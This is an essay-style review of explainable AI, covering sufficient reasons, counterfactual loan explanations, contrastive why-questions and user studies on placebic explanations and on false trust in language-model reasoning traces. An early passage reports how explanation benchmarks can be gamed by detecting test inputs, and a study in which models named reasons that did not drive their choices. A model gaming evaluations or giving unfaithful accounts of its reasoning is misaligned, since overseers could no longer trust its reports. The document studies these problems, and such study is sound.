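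A good ERASER score is much weaker than the guarantee in the formal definition, because the test deletes words once instead of trying every possible case. Sun points out that such deletions may also remove useful context. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes how a developer can game both scores by detecting whether the input is a full text or one of the test's cut-up versions. On a set of medical trial reports, the procedure raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen snippets from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 score, a measure of how well it answered, stayed at 58.2.

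Researchers can apply the same idea to the reasons that a language model gives for its own answers. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, had models match invented clients with financial advisors and name the three client details that mattered most. They then tested each detail three times in two ways:

necessity = share of trials in which changing the detail changes the choice

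sufficiency = share of trials in which keeping the detail and masking the other 17 preserves the choice

The study covered eight models, counting GPT-5.4 at each of four levels of reasoning effort as a separate model. In the advisor task, at least one detail the model hadn't named scored higher than the weakest one it had named in about 58% of answers, whether details were scored for necessity or sufficiency. In a second task, rating the risk of prompts, this happened in 26% of answers for necessity and 9% for sufficiency. More reasoning seemed to help. For GPT-5.4, the sufficiency figure in the advisor task fell from 76% with no reasoning to 40% at high effort.

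The 58% probably makes the models look worse than they are. Each client had 15 unnamed details, and the comparison takes the best of them. With only three trials, one or two could easily rank highest by chance. The prompts contained three or four risk factors, so there was usually little left to omit, which may explain much of the difference between the tasks.

Testing one detail at a time also misses facts that cause a decision jointly. If an applicant fails all three of the lender's conditions, meeting just one of them would not change the refusal. Each failure would therefore get a necessity score of zero, although together they are the whole reason for the decision.

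### What a counterfactual explanation adds

The man who fails all three conditions could get the same letter as the woman who fails two, saying "Your income is too low and you have missed a payment." Those two facts guarantee his refusal as well as hers. But she needs to fix only one of them to be approved, while he needs to fix two of his three problems, and neither can work this out from the letter.

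He has three sufficient reasons, one for each pair of failed conditions, while she has only one. Darwiche and Hirth prove that when a decision has a single sufficient reason, changing any one of the facts in it must change the decision. So an expert who knew that the lender had listed her only sufficient reason could infer that either repair would be enough. Darwiche and Hirth call all the sufficient reasons together the *complete reason*, which would show how many repairs each applicant needs.

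A sufficient reason doesn't necessarily show an applicant how much she would have to change to avoid refusal. A reason with exact values, such as an income of $33,500, guarantees refusal only for people with exactly that income. *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (2023) studies reasons that contain ranges. In its example, a system classes a patient as susceptible to a disease because she is 55 or older and has blood type A. "Income below $36,000 and a missed payment in the past 12 months" is a reason of this kind, and it would show the applicant how far her income is from the threshold.

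A counterfactual explanation states how large a change would have altered the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person who is told that the lender refused them a loan because their income was £30,000, and would have offered one at £45,000. The paper's definition assumes that everything else about the person stays the same. The woman could get either of two such explanations.

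| Explanation | What she learns | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason: "Your income is too low and you have missed a payment." | Both facts counted against her | That one repair is enough, and how much more she must earn |
| Counterfactual on income: "With an income of $36,000, you would have got the loan." | A rise of $2,500 is enough | That the missed payment counted too, and that her time in the job must stay above two years |
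| Counterfactual on payments: "Without the missed payment, you would have got the loan." | Her payment record alone could have changed the result | That her income counted too, and that the payment will stop counting in about five months |

She can't undo a missed payment, but she can wait, which is her easiest route. She can learn this from the last explanation only if she knows about the 12-month limit.

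The income counterfactual looks more practical but could harm her. If she takes a better-paid job elsewhere, she meets the income condition but no longer has two years in her current job, so the lender refuses her again. The explanation was true only if everything else stayed the same. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) uses a similar case to show that a model's inputs don't map neatly onto things people can do.

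Wachter and colleagues would ideally choose the counterfactual that changes as little as possible. That requires measuring different kinds of change on a common scale, and there is no obvious way to say whether $2,500 of income is a smaller change than one missed payment. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that several varied counterfactuals will often help more than the one that changes the least.

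Lenders often give neither a sufficient reason nor a counterfactual. In the United States they usually send a short list of "principal reasons", often the features that score highest under a feature attribution method such as SHAP or LIME. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) measured how often such a list, with up to four features, includes no feature that the applicant could change to win approval without changing anything else. With a logistic regression model and data on home-equity credit, this was true of 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists.

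Of the applicants whom the model refused, 22.2% couldn't have gained approval through any change open to them, and another 36.8% would have had to change two or more features at once. Even a perfect method could therefore have identified a single change that would have led to approval for only 41.0%. SHAP identified one for 22.7%, a little over half of that maximum. On a German credit dataset, 74.2% of refused applicants had such a change available, but SHAP didn't identify it for any of them. Removing features that nobody can change, such as age, helped somewhat but left most lists on both datasets without such a change.

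Knowing which feature to change may not be enough either, if the applicant doesn't know whether to raise or lower it. With a more complex model and a third dataset, one applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 could have got the loan by changing that income, but only by reducing it by at least 581. Almost anyone who saw "monthly income" on a list of reasons would have tried to earn more.

Cheon and colleagues also construct a small example in which the most accurate model approves only people under 60 who have savings of at least $60,000. A woman of 62 with little saved has two sufficient reasons for her refusal, her age and her low savings, since either guarantees it. If the lender's letter named only her savings, the explanation would be accurate and sufficient, but she could save for years and still be refused because of her age.

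### How much the recipient needs

The definition of a sufficient reason resembles the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity. Under this maxim, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, speakers should be as informative as required, and no more. A sufficient reason likewise contains just enough facts to guarantee the decision. But for Grice, the purpose of the conversation determines how much information is required, whereas in the formal definition the purpose is always to guarantee the output. Judging whether an explanation is sufficient for its recipient therefore requires knowing what the recipient is trying to do, as well as the model and the file.

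According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani et al., 2025), engineers often misjudge whether an explanation is sufficient when they hand a model over to its users. They may deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have explained the model. The users want to know how the prediction would change if they did something different and whether they can trust the data in all conditions, and the list shows neither.

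People usually want an explanation to give only some of the causes. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which reviews research on how people explain things to each other, reports that they pick one or two causes out of a very large number. They tend to prefer unusual causes, and they usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. When a driverless taxi stops for a pedestrian, its working brakes are as much a cause as the pedestrian, but a passenger is unlikely to want to hear about the brakes. If the taxi stops for steam, the passenger may well want to know why it didn't drive on, as a human driver would have.

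Selection is therefore a normal part of explaining, but it gives the explainer a lot of power, because listeners draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. In an example from eCampusOntario's *Pragmatics*, Aya asks whether Raj fed the cat and cleaned the litterbox, and Bo replies, "He fed the cat." Aya concludes that Raj didn't clean the litterbox, although Bo never said so. Similarly, the van buyer's letter mentions only her high debts, so she will probably assume that her income was acceptable, even though an extra $4,000 a year would have got her the loan.

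Philosophers call such an unstated conclusion an implicature, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "misleading without lying" among its uses. Darwiche and Hirth's example of a college admissions system shows how a sufficient reason could mislead in this way. The system admits Susan, who passed the entrance exam, has high grades and comes from a rich town. Her exam result and grades are a sufficient reason for admitting her, and the college could truthfully give that reason. But her exam result and home town are also a sufficient reason, so she would have been admitted even with poor grades. Anyone who heard only the first reason would think that the college ignored wealth. In 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise made a much more serious omission when it reported a crash to regulators without mentioning that its car had dragged the pedestrian.

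Even an honest lender can select the wrong reasons to give an applicant it has refused. Barocas and colleagues compare two reasonable ways to choose them. Official guidance in the United States suggests naming the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below an average, but those may be serious weaknesses that she can't fix soon. A counterfactual explanation names the smallest change that would have led to approval, but may not mention the weakness that counted most against her. The lender chooses the method, and so decides whether the letter is suited to an applicant who wants to know what was held against her or one who wants to try again.

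Giving her everything would avoid that problem, but a decision can have so many sufficient reasons that the complete reason is far too long to read. The extreme case is a copy of the model's weights, which *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) describes as a completely faithful but unreadable explanation. The EU Court of Justice has held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

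Too much detail can also mislead. In a passage quoted in the blog post *logic and conversation* (2020), Grice says that surplus information may raise side issues, and that listeners may assume there was some particular point in mentioning it. If the letter listed "three years in current job" among the facts the lender had considered, the applicant might reasonably think three years was too short. The language models that added one unnecessary fact to their reasons could mislead an auditor in the same way.

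Sometimes a speaker can't be as informative as the listener wants without guessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, in an earlier version of its entry on Grice, that the demand for enough information can conflict with the demand for evidence. A taxi that detects something in its lane but can't identify it could announce "an object" or guess that it is a cyclist. A passenger may prefer the more specific announcement even though it is more likely to be false.

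A short letter would probably be enough for the woman who failed two of the lender's conditions. It would say that the lender requires two of three conditions, that she met only the one about her job, and that she could get the loan by earning $2,500 more or by applying again in five months, provided she stays in her job. The letter would also reveal the lender's entire rule. A lender with three simple conditions might not mind, but Barocas and colleagues expect companies with valuable models to resist explanations that reveal too much about those models.

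## What it means for an explanation to be useful

An explanation is useful if it helps the recipient do what they need it for. That depends on who the recipient is, what they are asking and what they plan to do with the answer. When the driverless taxi stopped for steam, the announcement "Stopping for an object on the road" could have helped a remote operator, who could check the camera, see that the lane was clear and let the taxi drive on. It was of little use to the passenger, who had no controls, and no use to the delivery driver behind, who couldn't hear it.

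"Better able" also implies a comparison. To tell whether an explanation was useful, we need some idea of how the recipient would have done without it, or with a different one.

### What people are asking when they ask "why"

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. The same words can express several different why-questions, so he identifies each one by three components:

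Q = (P, X, R)

The topic P is the fact that needs explaining. The contrast class X contains P and the alternatives that didn't happen. The relevance relation R fixes what sort of reason the questioner wants. An answer has the form "P, rather than anything else in X, because A", where A is true and is the sort of reason R picks out.

Suppose someone asks why Adam ate the apple. If they mean why he ate the apple rather than the pear, a good answer is that Eve offered him an apple. If they mean why he ate it rather than refusing it, they want to know his motives. "Because he was hungry" might answer the second question but doesn't help with the first. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* adds another version, why Adam rather than Satan ate the apple.

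The same applies to the bank's refusal of the van buyer. She earns $40,000, and the bank's file lists her debts as $32,000. Suppose the bank approved her brother and a colleague.

| Her question | What the loan model shows | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why me, rather than my brother, who earns $40,000 and owes $25,000? | z is −0.2 for her and 0.5 for him | Her debts |
| Why me, rather than my colleague, who earns $50,000 and owes $32,000? | z is −0.2 for her and 0.3 for the colleague | Her income |
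| Why a refusal, rather than a smaller loan? | Nothing, because the size of the loan isn't an input | The bank's policy on how to use the score |

A letter that named only her debts would answer the question about her brother, but not the one about her colleague, who owes just as much. No explanation of the model, however detailed, would answer the question about a smaller loan.

A contrast also makes the explainer's job easier. *Explainable AI* (2017) reports the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that someone who answers a contrastive question only has to find the difference between two cases, and may not need to know all the causes. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) adds that people tend to ask such questions when an event surprises them. The alternative they have in mind, called the foil, is then what they expected, and they often don't mention it. When the taxi stopped for steam, the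 passenger's foil was driving on. An engineer who knows that the taxi stops for anything it can't identify may instead wonder why it registered steam as an object at all.

In conversation, people can usually guess the foil or ask about it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Tim Miller's review of more than 250 papers on how people explain things, describes explanation as social because explainers adapt what they say to what they think the listener already believes. A bank that sends everyone the same form letter can't do this. Miller also found that statistical generalisations rarely satisfy people unless they come with the underlying cause. "People with debts like yours often fall behind" would leave the van buyer wondering why that applies to her.

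*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that explanation is entirely contrastive, and thinks traditional theories could handle the contrasts anyway. This dispute matters little to someone writing a refusal letter, because explaining one refusal is simpler than explaining a whole model, whichever side is right.

The relevance relation R matters as much as the contrast. In van Fraassen's example, a person can answer the question of why blood circulates through the body with "because the heart pumps it" or "to bring oxygen to the tissues". Similarly, a passenger who asks why the taxi has stopped may want to know what triggered the brakes or what the taxi is waiting for. Sometimes the question rests on a mistake. A passenger who asks "Why did it brake for nothing?" assumes that the software registered nothing, and the most helpful response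 is to correct that assumption.

Van Fraassen judges an answer by how likely it is to be true, how strongly it favours what happened over the alternatives, and how it compares with other possible answers. He says he is less confident about this part of his theory. In one of his examples, a university admitted a lower share of women than of men because women tended to apply to the departments that rejected more people. Each department admitted women and men at about the same rate. The department Janet applied to is therefore a better answer to why the university rejected her than "She is a woman", which seems to explain it but adds nothing once we know that she applied to study history.

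The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen has no adequate way to limit what counts as a relevant reason. If someone wants an astrological reason for a refusal, nothing in the theory clearly rules one out. For automated decisions, accuracy is a fairly natural limit. The recipient can choose what sort of reason to ask for, but the reason given should be part of what produced the decision.

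Even a perfect explanation of why something happened may not tell the recipient what they need to know. The passengers stranded on the ring road in Wuhan, for example, needed to know whether to stay in their cars.

### Understanding, satisfaction and trust

Researchers who want to know whether an explanation is useful often measure satisfaction, trust or understanding instead, because these are easier to measure. *Satisfaction* is the feeling that an explanation was good, *trust* is willingness to rely on the system, and *understanding* is knowing how the system behaves or why it did what it did. People can have all three and still not know what to do. Trust helps only when the system is reliable, so an explanation that leads people to trust a faulty automated taxi is worse than no explanation.

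People also misjudge their own understanding. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their understanding of an AI system lower after taking a test on it.

### How to measure usefulness for each purpose

The right measure depends on what the recipient is trying to do.

| Purpose | Example | What researchers can measure |
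|---|---|---|
| Predict the system | A safety driver wants to know when the taxi will brake | How well people predict its decisions (forward simulation) |
| Make a better decision with the system's advice | A doctor grades a tumour with an AI system's help | How often the final decision is right, compared with the person alone and the system alone |
| Know when to accept an output | A student checks an AI system's answer | How often people accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones (appropriate reliance) |
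| Find a fault | An engineer looks for a flaw in the driving software | How many planted faults people find |
| Contest or reverse a decision | The van buyer challenges her refusal | How many mistaken refusals applicants get overturned |

Forward simulation is the most common test of understanding, and researchers usually mark each prediction right or wrong. This can hide a lot. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, in *Loss in Value*, asked 69 people to predict an AI player's moves in an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe, and scored them by how far off they were:

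error = | value of the move the AI chose − value of the move the person predicted |

The value of a move is the AI's own estimate of its chance of winning minus its chance of losing. Suppose the AI gives its chosen square a value of 0.60, another square 0.58 and a third −0.20. Someone who predicts the second square has an error of 0.02, while someone who predicts the third has an error of 0.80. Right-or-wrong marking would count both predictions as equally wrong, even though the first person has probably understood the AI's play quite well.

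Hamid and colleagues compared two versions of the explanations over 17 predictions. Marking answers right or wrong showed a visible difference between the versions on only one prediction, while the finer measure showed differences on six. The cause seemed to be a list of the AI's five best moves, which only one version included. Over a third of the people who had the list praised its usefulness in their comments. It was a good guide to the next move in three of the six cases, but in the other three the latest move had changed the course of the game and made the list out of date, and it misled people who kept choosing from it.

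A person who can predict a system's output well may still make poor decisions with it. Shymanski and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues, who argue that neither people's ratings nor tests of their understanding are a good guide to how well a person and an AI system will perform together. When an explanation is meant to improve joint decisions, researchers have to measure those decisions directly, as in the earlier example of the doctor and the brain scans.

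Measuring appropriate reliance takes two figures, how often people accept right answers and how often they reject wrong ones, because one can improve at the other's expense. An explanation that persuades people to accept everything will raise their acceptance of both right and wrong answers to 100%. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that Schemmer and colleagues proposed measuring the two separately.

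Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested how useful explanations are for finding faults, using a task that resembles debugging. They trained AI players of the video game Ms. Pac-Man for four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. Then they showed 100 people explanations of single decisions and asked which of the four goals the player had, so a person who guessed would be right 25% of the time. An engineer faces a similar problem when training has taught a driving system something other than what the company intended.

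| Explanation | Goals correctly identified | Rated ease of identifying the goal (1 to 5) | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the player's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

People felt that they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but their answers with it were barely better than guessing. Even when they were "very confident" with the sentence, they were right only 20.8% of the time. They rated the forecast lowest, yet it came second in accuracy. Much of its success came from one goal, losing a life, which people could identify by the minus sign because it was the only goal with negative rewards. With the saliency map, the most popular choice was wrong for every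 goal.

The participants were members of the public rather than engineers, and some said the task or the explanations had confused them. Professionals might do better. Still, anyone who judged these explanations by asking people how well they understood them would have rated a nearly useless one almost as highly as the best.

A measure of how well an explanation helps applicants contest decisions would have to count both the mistaken refusals they overturn and the correct refusals they appeal without success. Otherwise a bank could score well by encouraging everyone to appeal. For applicants who would rather reapply, the test would be whether people who received a particular letter were more likely to get a loan the next time.

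### Explanations with no content

"We refused your application because it did not meet our lending criteria" has the form of a reason, but the applicant learns nothing from it. It would even fully satisfy van Fraassen's test of favouring refusal over approval, because failing the criteria guarantees a refusal. Researchers call such explanations *placebic*. The psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues introduced the idea in 1978, when they found that people would accept uninformative reasons for small inconveniences.

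Shymanski and colleagues tested whether people can tell placebic explanations from ones with content, which the researchers call *actionable*. Americans can start drawing a Social Security pension at any age from 62 to 70, and those who file later get larger monthly payments. The researchers asked 189 people to choose the filing ages that would bring the most money to invented individuals and couples. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the best ages. A third saw nothing more. Another third also got a placebic explanation, such as that filing at 70 would bring this person the most in the long run. The rest got an actionable one, such as that this person would live a long time and should therefore file later to get larger payments.

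Everyone then did ten more cases without help, for bonus money. The average error per choice was 2.52 years for people who had received actionable explanations, 3.05 years for those who had received placebic ones and 2.87 years for those who had received none. The difference between the actionable and placebic groups was statistically significant (p = 0.0025). Actionable explanations also led to significantly larger bonuses than no explanation, but the difference in error between those two groups was just short of significant (p = 0.07). Placebic explanations were no better than no explanation for either error or bonuses.

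In the survey afterwards, people were about equally satisfied with the AI agent whichever kind of explanation they had received, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Actionable explanations scored somewhat higher for helping people understand the cases, but the study could show neither a real difference nor that the two kinds were equivalent, so a larger study might find that people do notice a difference. People who did well on the test also tended to give higher ratings for understanding. Satisfaction with the agent, which companies like to ask about, had almost no relation to performance.

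The same team had found similar results with chess in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025). People practised puzzles with an AI assistant that recommended moves. A placebic explanation was that the move was the most advantageous, while an actionable one was, for example, that the move used a pawn to attack the king and rook at once. The researchers scored each puzzle by speed and number of moves.

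| Explanation | Score in practice, with help | Score in the test, without help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebic | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Actionable | 0.126 | 0.129 |

During practice, the people given placebic explanations scored highest, significantly above those given no explanations. Once the help stopped, they scored lowest, significantly below those given actionable explanations. If the study had ended after the practice section, its results would have favoured the empty explanations. None of the survey questions showed a difference between the groups. The sample was small, though, and the researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts as incomplete, too slow or full of mistakes.

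In both studies, the explanations were meant to help people learn a skill, and the researchers wrote them themselves. The results therefore apply most directly to teaching, as the researchers acknowledge. A loan applicant who wants to correct her file has a different purpose, but she has even more reason to want an explanation with content, because she can't practise on other applications first.

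Shymanski and colleagues suggest that placebic explanations can be useful for people who want only brief reassurance, such as a patient who wants to know that a prescription is for the right illness. They also describe a self-driving car that takes the same detour round roadworks every day and eventually no longer needs to explain it. But placebic explanations reassure people just as well when something is wrong. The team cites a small study of a nutrition app, in which Eiband and colleagues found that placebic explanations raised people's trust about as much as real ones did.

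### Persuading people of wrong answers

An explanation can contain a lot of information and still make people worse at spotting mistakes. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree more with an AI system's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were right. Palod and colleagues, who cite that finding, studied whether it holds for the explanations that come with language models' answers.

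Researchers recruited people who had finished high school and showed each of them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve. Each problem came with an answer from the language model DeepSeek R1, and the researchers made sure that exactly half the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

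There were five groups of 25. One saw only the answer. Another also saw the model's reasoning trace (its chain of thought), and a third saw a summary of the trace. A fourth saw a one-sided explanation, which a different model wrote afterwards under instructions to explain why the answer was correct. The last saw arguments both for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
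|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased "false trust" compared with no explanation. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, shown in the last column of the table. But the group with no explanation had the highest false trust, so the conclusion doesn't match the figures. They acknowledge that group's high figure in a footnote and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge.

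The measure gives odd results because it also depends on how many right answers people accept. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the group with no explanation would accept about 60 right and 54 wrong, so 47% of the answers it accepted would be wrong. The one-sided group would accept about 74 right and 58 wrong, so 44% would be wrong. It therefore got a better score despite accepting more wrong answers. The column for wrong answers accepted is a better guide to over-reliance, and in that column the reasoning trace made almost no difference (54.0% against 54.2%).

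The significance tests support a narrower claim. Each compares one group with the group that saw both sides, so none tests whether a trace, a summary or a one-sided explanation was better or worse than no explanation. Two of the 12 tests on people's judgments were significant. The one-sided group accepted more wrong answers than the two-sided group (p = 0.017), and the group with no explanation made fewer correct judgments than the two-sided group (p = 0.032). Chance could easily produce one or two such results in 12 tests. Without the statistical model's adjustments for individual people and problems, the differences in percentages are all compatible with no effect. The study gives moderate evidence that arguments on both sides are safer than arguments on one side, and very little evidence about whether explaining an answer is worse than giving no explanation.

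The study is more convincing on whether people can tell when an explanation has helped them. After each problem, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations and 56.5% of the reasoning traces. But the model that wrote the one-sided explanations was given only the problem and the answer, so it had no record of how DeepSeek R1 had reached that answer. Participants also accepted wrong answers most often with the explanations they found most helpful.

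When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace may have been a useful warning. When people saw arguments on both sides instead, they judged better if they felt helped (64.0% correct against 50.9%). A company that only asked its users whether an explanation had helped couldn't tell which of these patterns applied.

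Prior knowledge also seemed to matter. On problems participants claimed to know immediately, those with no explanation judged 80.0% of the answers correctly, compared with 61.5% for those who saw both sides. On problems they thought they might solve with more time, the figures were 47.4% and 64.0%. These subgroups are small and the researchers didn't test the differences, but it makes sense that arguments against a right answer would only distract someone who already knows it.

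The results also depend on half of the answers being wrong, which is far more than most people would tolerate from a system they use every day. Suppose that 90% were right and that people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study. The reasoning trace would then lead to correct judgments 72% of the time, compared with 66% for arguments on both sides. This calculation is rough, because people would probably accept more answers from a more reliable system. But it shows that which explanation is more useful may depend on how often the system is right, unless mistakes are very harmful.

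### Making answers cheaper to check

The participants in that study couldn't check the answers, because the researchers had chosen problems that were too hard for them. In ordinary life people often can check, but it takes time. Suppose there is a probability p that an answer is wrong, that accepting a wrong answer costs L, and that a check costs c and always finds the mistake. Checking is then worthwhile if

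p × L > c

If one answer in ten is wrong and each mistake costs $20, checking an answer saves at most $2 on average. Someone who needs ten minutes to check, and values that time at $5, is better off accepting every answer, so this kind of over-reliance is reasonable. A longer, more persuasive explanation won't reduce it and may take more time to read. An explanation that cuts checking to two minutes, or $1 of the person's time, will reduce it because checking then saves more than it costs.

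An AI system may give a page of algebra to show that x = 3 solves x³ − 2x = 21, but a student could easily miss an error in it. If the system instead shows the student how to put 3 back into the equation, they get 27 − 6 = 21 and can check the answer in seconds. Similarly, the taxi could show the passenger its camera picture with an outline round the "object". The passenger would see at once that the outline surrounds steam, which they could not tell from the announcement alone, even though it was accurate.

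Experiments seem to fit this account. Palod and colleagues report that, in a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. Readers can check an answer against a source, and a contradiction in the text shows them where to look. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, whom Palod and colleagues also cite, argue that explanations rarely help people and AI systems do better together than either would alone, and that an explanation's value depends on whether people can use it to verify the answer.

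Making people more suspicious in general works less well. Bo and colleagues tested several ways of discouraging over-reliance on language models. These reduced over-reliance but didn't improve appropriate reliance, presumably because people also became more reluctant to accept right answers. Zhang and colleagues showed people the system's confidence in each output. People's trust followed the confidence scores, as it should, but their decisions didn't improve, because they still couldn't tell right from wrong among outputs with the same score. Arguments on both sides may have some of the same weakness. For one correct exam answer, the arguments against it mostly listed slips that a student might make with that sort of problem, and the actual solution contained none of them.

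In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) argues that explanations of black-box models have no ethical value. If people can verify an output independently, he says, they don't need the explanation. A doctor who has a biopsy result doesn't need to know which edge pattern made the software classify a mole as cancerous. If people can't verify the output, as when a system picks the "best" candidate for a job, they would have to judge the system's reasons, but they can't tell whether the explanation reports those reasons correctly. He compares explaining such a system to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without letting the two speak.

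He does accept that explanations can have scientific value. An explanation that points to an unexpected feature of cancerous moles could give researchers something to test, even if it describes the model imperfectly. A chess player could likewise learn from the ideas behind a computer's move.

His argument about verification is too simple because it treats checking as either possible or impossible. Biopsies cost money and leave scars, so doctors don't perform one on every mole that the software calls harmless. An explanation showing that the software had ignored half of a mole could help a doctor decide which of those cases to look at again. Explanations of black boxes can also be tested to some extent, as researchers showed when they renamed a function's parameters and the model's error almost disappeared.

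Robbins's argument is stronger for discrimination. A loan model that never receives an applicant's race can still use substitutes for it, such as an address or a combination of inputs that nobody would recognise. A bank employee who reads a list of important features could easily approve a decision based on such a substitute. The van buyer can't detect this either, but she could check a list of the debts in her file against her bank statements in a few minutes and find the loan she has already repaid.

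## Whether an accurate and sufficient explanation must be useful

A list of the debts in her file would help the van buyer because it would be true and would contain the entry she needs. It is natural to think that this holds in general, and that anyone who gets a true and full enough account of a decision will be better off for it. The argument needs four premises:

1. The recipient's purpose depends on certain facts about the decision.
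2. An accurate and sufficient explanation states those facts.
3. The recipient can take them in.
4. The recipient can act on them.

Any of the four can fail even when the explanation is accurate and sufficient to account for the decision. The conclusion seems safe because all four hold in many ordinary cases.

### How the argument can fail

The recipient may need facts about the world rather than about the decision, as the stranded passengers in Wuhan did. A regulator who wants to know whether a lender discriminates can have the same problem. According to *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023), knowing exactly how a model uses harmless-looking inputs isn't enough to certify that it is fair. The regulator could read the weight on "years at current address" correctly and still not know how closely that input tracks ethnicity in a particular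 city. A better explanation of the decision won't provide the traffic advice the passengers need or the population data the regulator needs.

Whether a sufficient explanation states the facts the recipient needs depends on what "sufficient" means. Suppose a driverless taxi will pass a parked lorry only if the oncoming lane is clear and there is at least one metre of clearance. It stops behind a lorry and sends its remote operator the message "Clearance below one metre." The message is sufficient in the sense that the fact it states guarantees the stop. But the operator is allowed to approve clearances down to 0.7 metres, so she needs to know the measured clearance and whether anything is coming the other way, and the message includes neither.

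The obvious way to repair the premise is to call an explanation sufficient only if it contains everything the recipient's purpose requires. The premise is then true by definition, but the argument assumes much of its conclusion.

A recipient can also understand an explanation fully and be unable to act on it. A passenger may be able to tell from the taxi's camera picture that it has stopped for steam, but she is still stuck if she has no controls and no way to contact the operator. An applicant may receive an excellent explanation the day after the deadline for appeals. The passenger needs a button for reporting that the lane is clear, and the applicant needs a later deadline, neither of which is part of the explanation.

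The argument also leaves out a condition, which is that the recipient doesn't already have the information in a usable form. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it improves decisions. They prove a result that sounds paradoxical. Let R be the average score of an ideal decision-maker, who knows how such cases usually turn out and draws every correct conclusion from the information available. Then

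R(inputs, output, explanation) = R(inputs, output)

A program computes the explanation from the inputs and the output, so an ideal decision-maker who has both could work out anything the explanation reveals about the right choice. A doctor who has the X-ray gains from a heatmap only because she isn't ideal. It may draw her attention to a shadow in the image that she had overlooked. The result doesn't apply to the van buyer, who hasn't seen her file and couldn't deduce, even with perfect reasoning, that the bank recorded her debts as $32,000.

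Guo and colleagues suggest first testing people without explanations to find out what they are missing. In one experiment they reanalysed, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Most explanations added almost nothing that people's own judgements didn't already reflect, and on average they changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points.

### Whether people can take in a correct explanation

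If the recipient already has the inputs, an explanation of them can help only by making up for some limit in how the recipient uses them. Experiments can test whether it does. Baer and colleagues were the first to vary the accuracy of explanations in controlled steps and measure what people understood.

Researchers showed 200 people wavy lines of 200 points each. Every line contained either a planted peak, which made it class A, or a planted valley, which made it class B. The planted feature was 30 points wide and sat at a random position among natural peaks and valleys of similar size. A coloured heatmap marked the part of the line on which an AI system had supposedly based its classification. No AI system was involved, so the researchers knew exactly what a correct explanation would be. One group saw correctly placed heatmaps. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the highlighted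 region sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the planted feature.

Each participant predicted the classes of 20 lines and learned after each one what the "AI" had decided. They then predicted 20 more without feedback. Someone who guessed would be right half the time.

| Correctness of the heatmaps | People | Correct predictions in the test | People who could name the real pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
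| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

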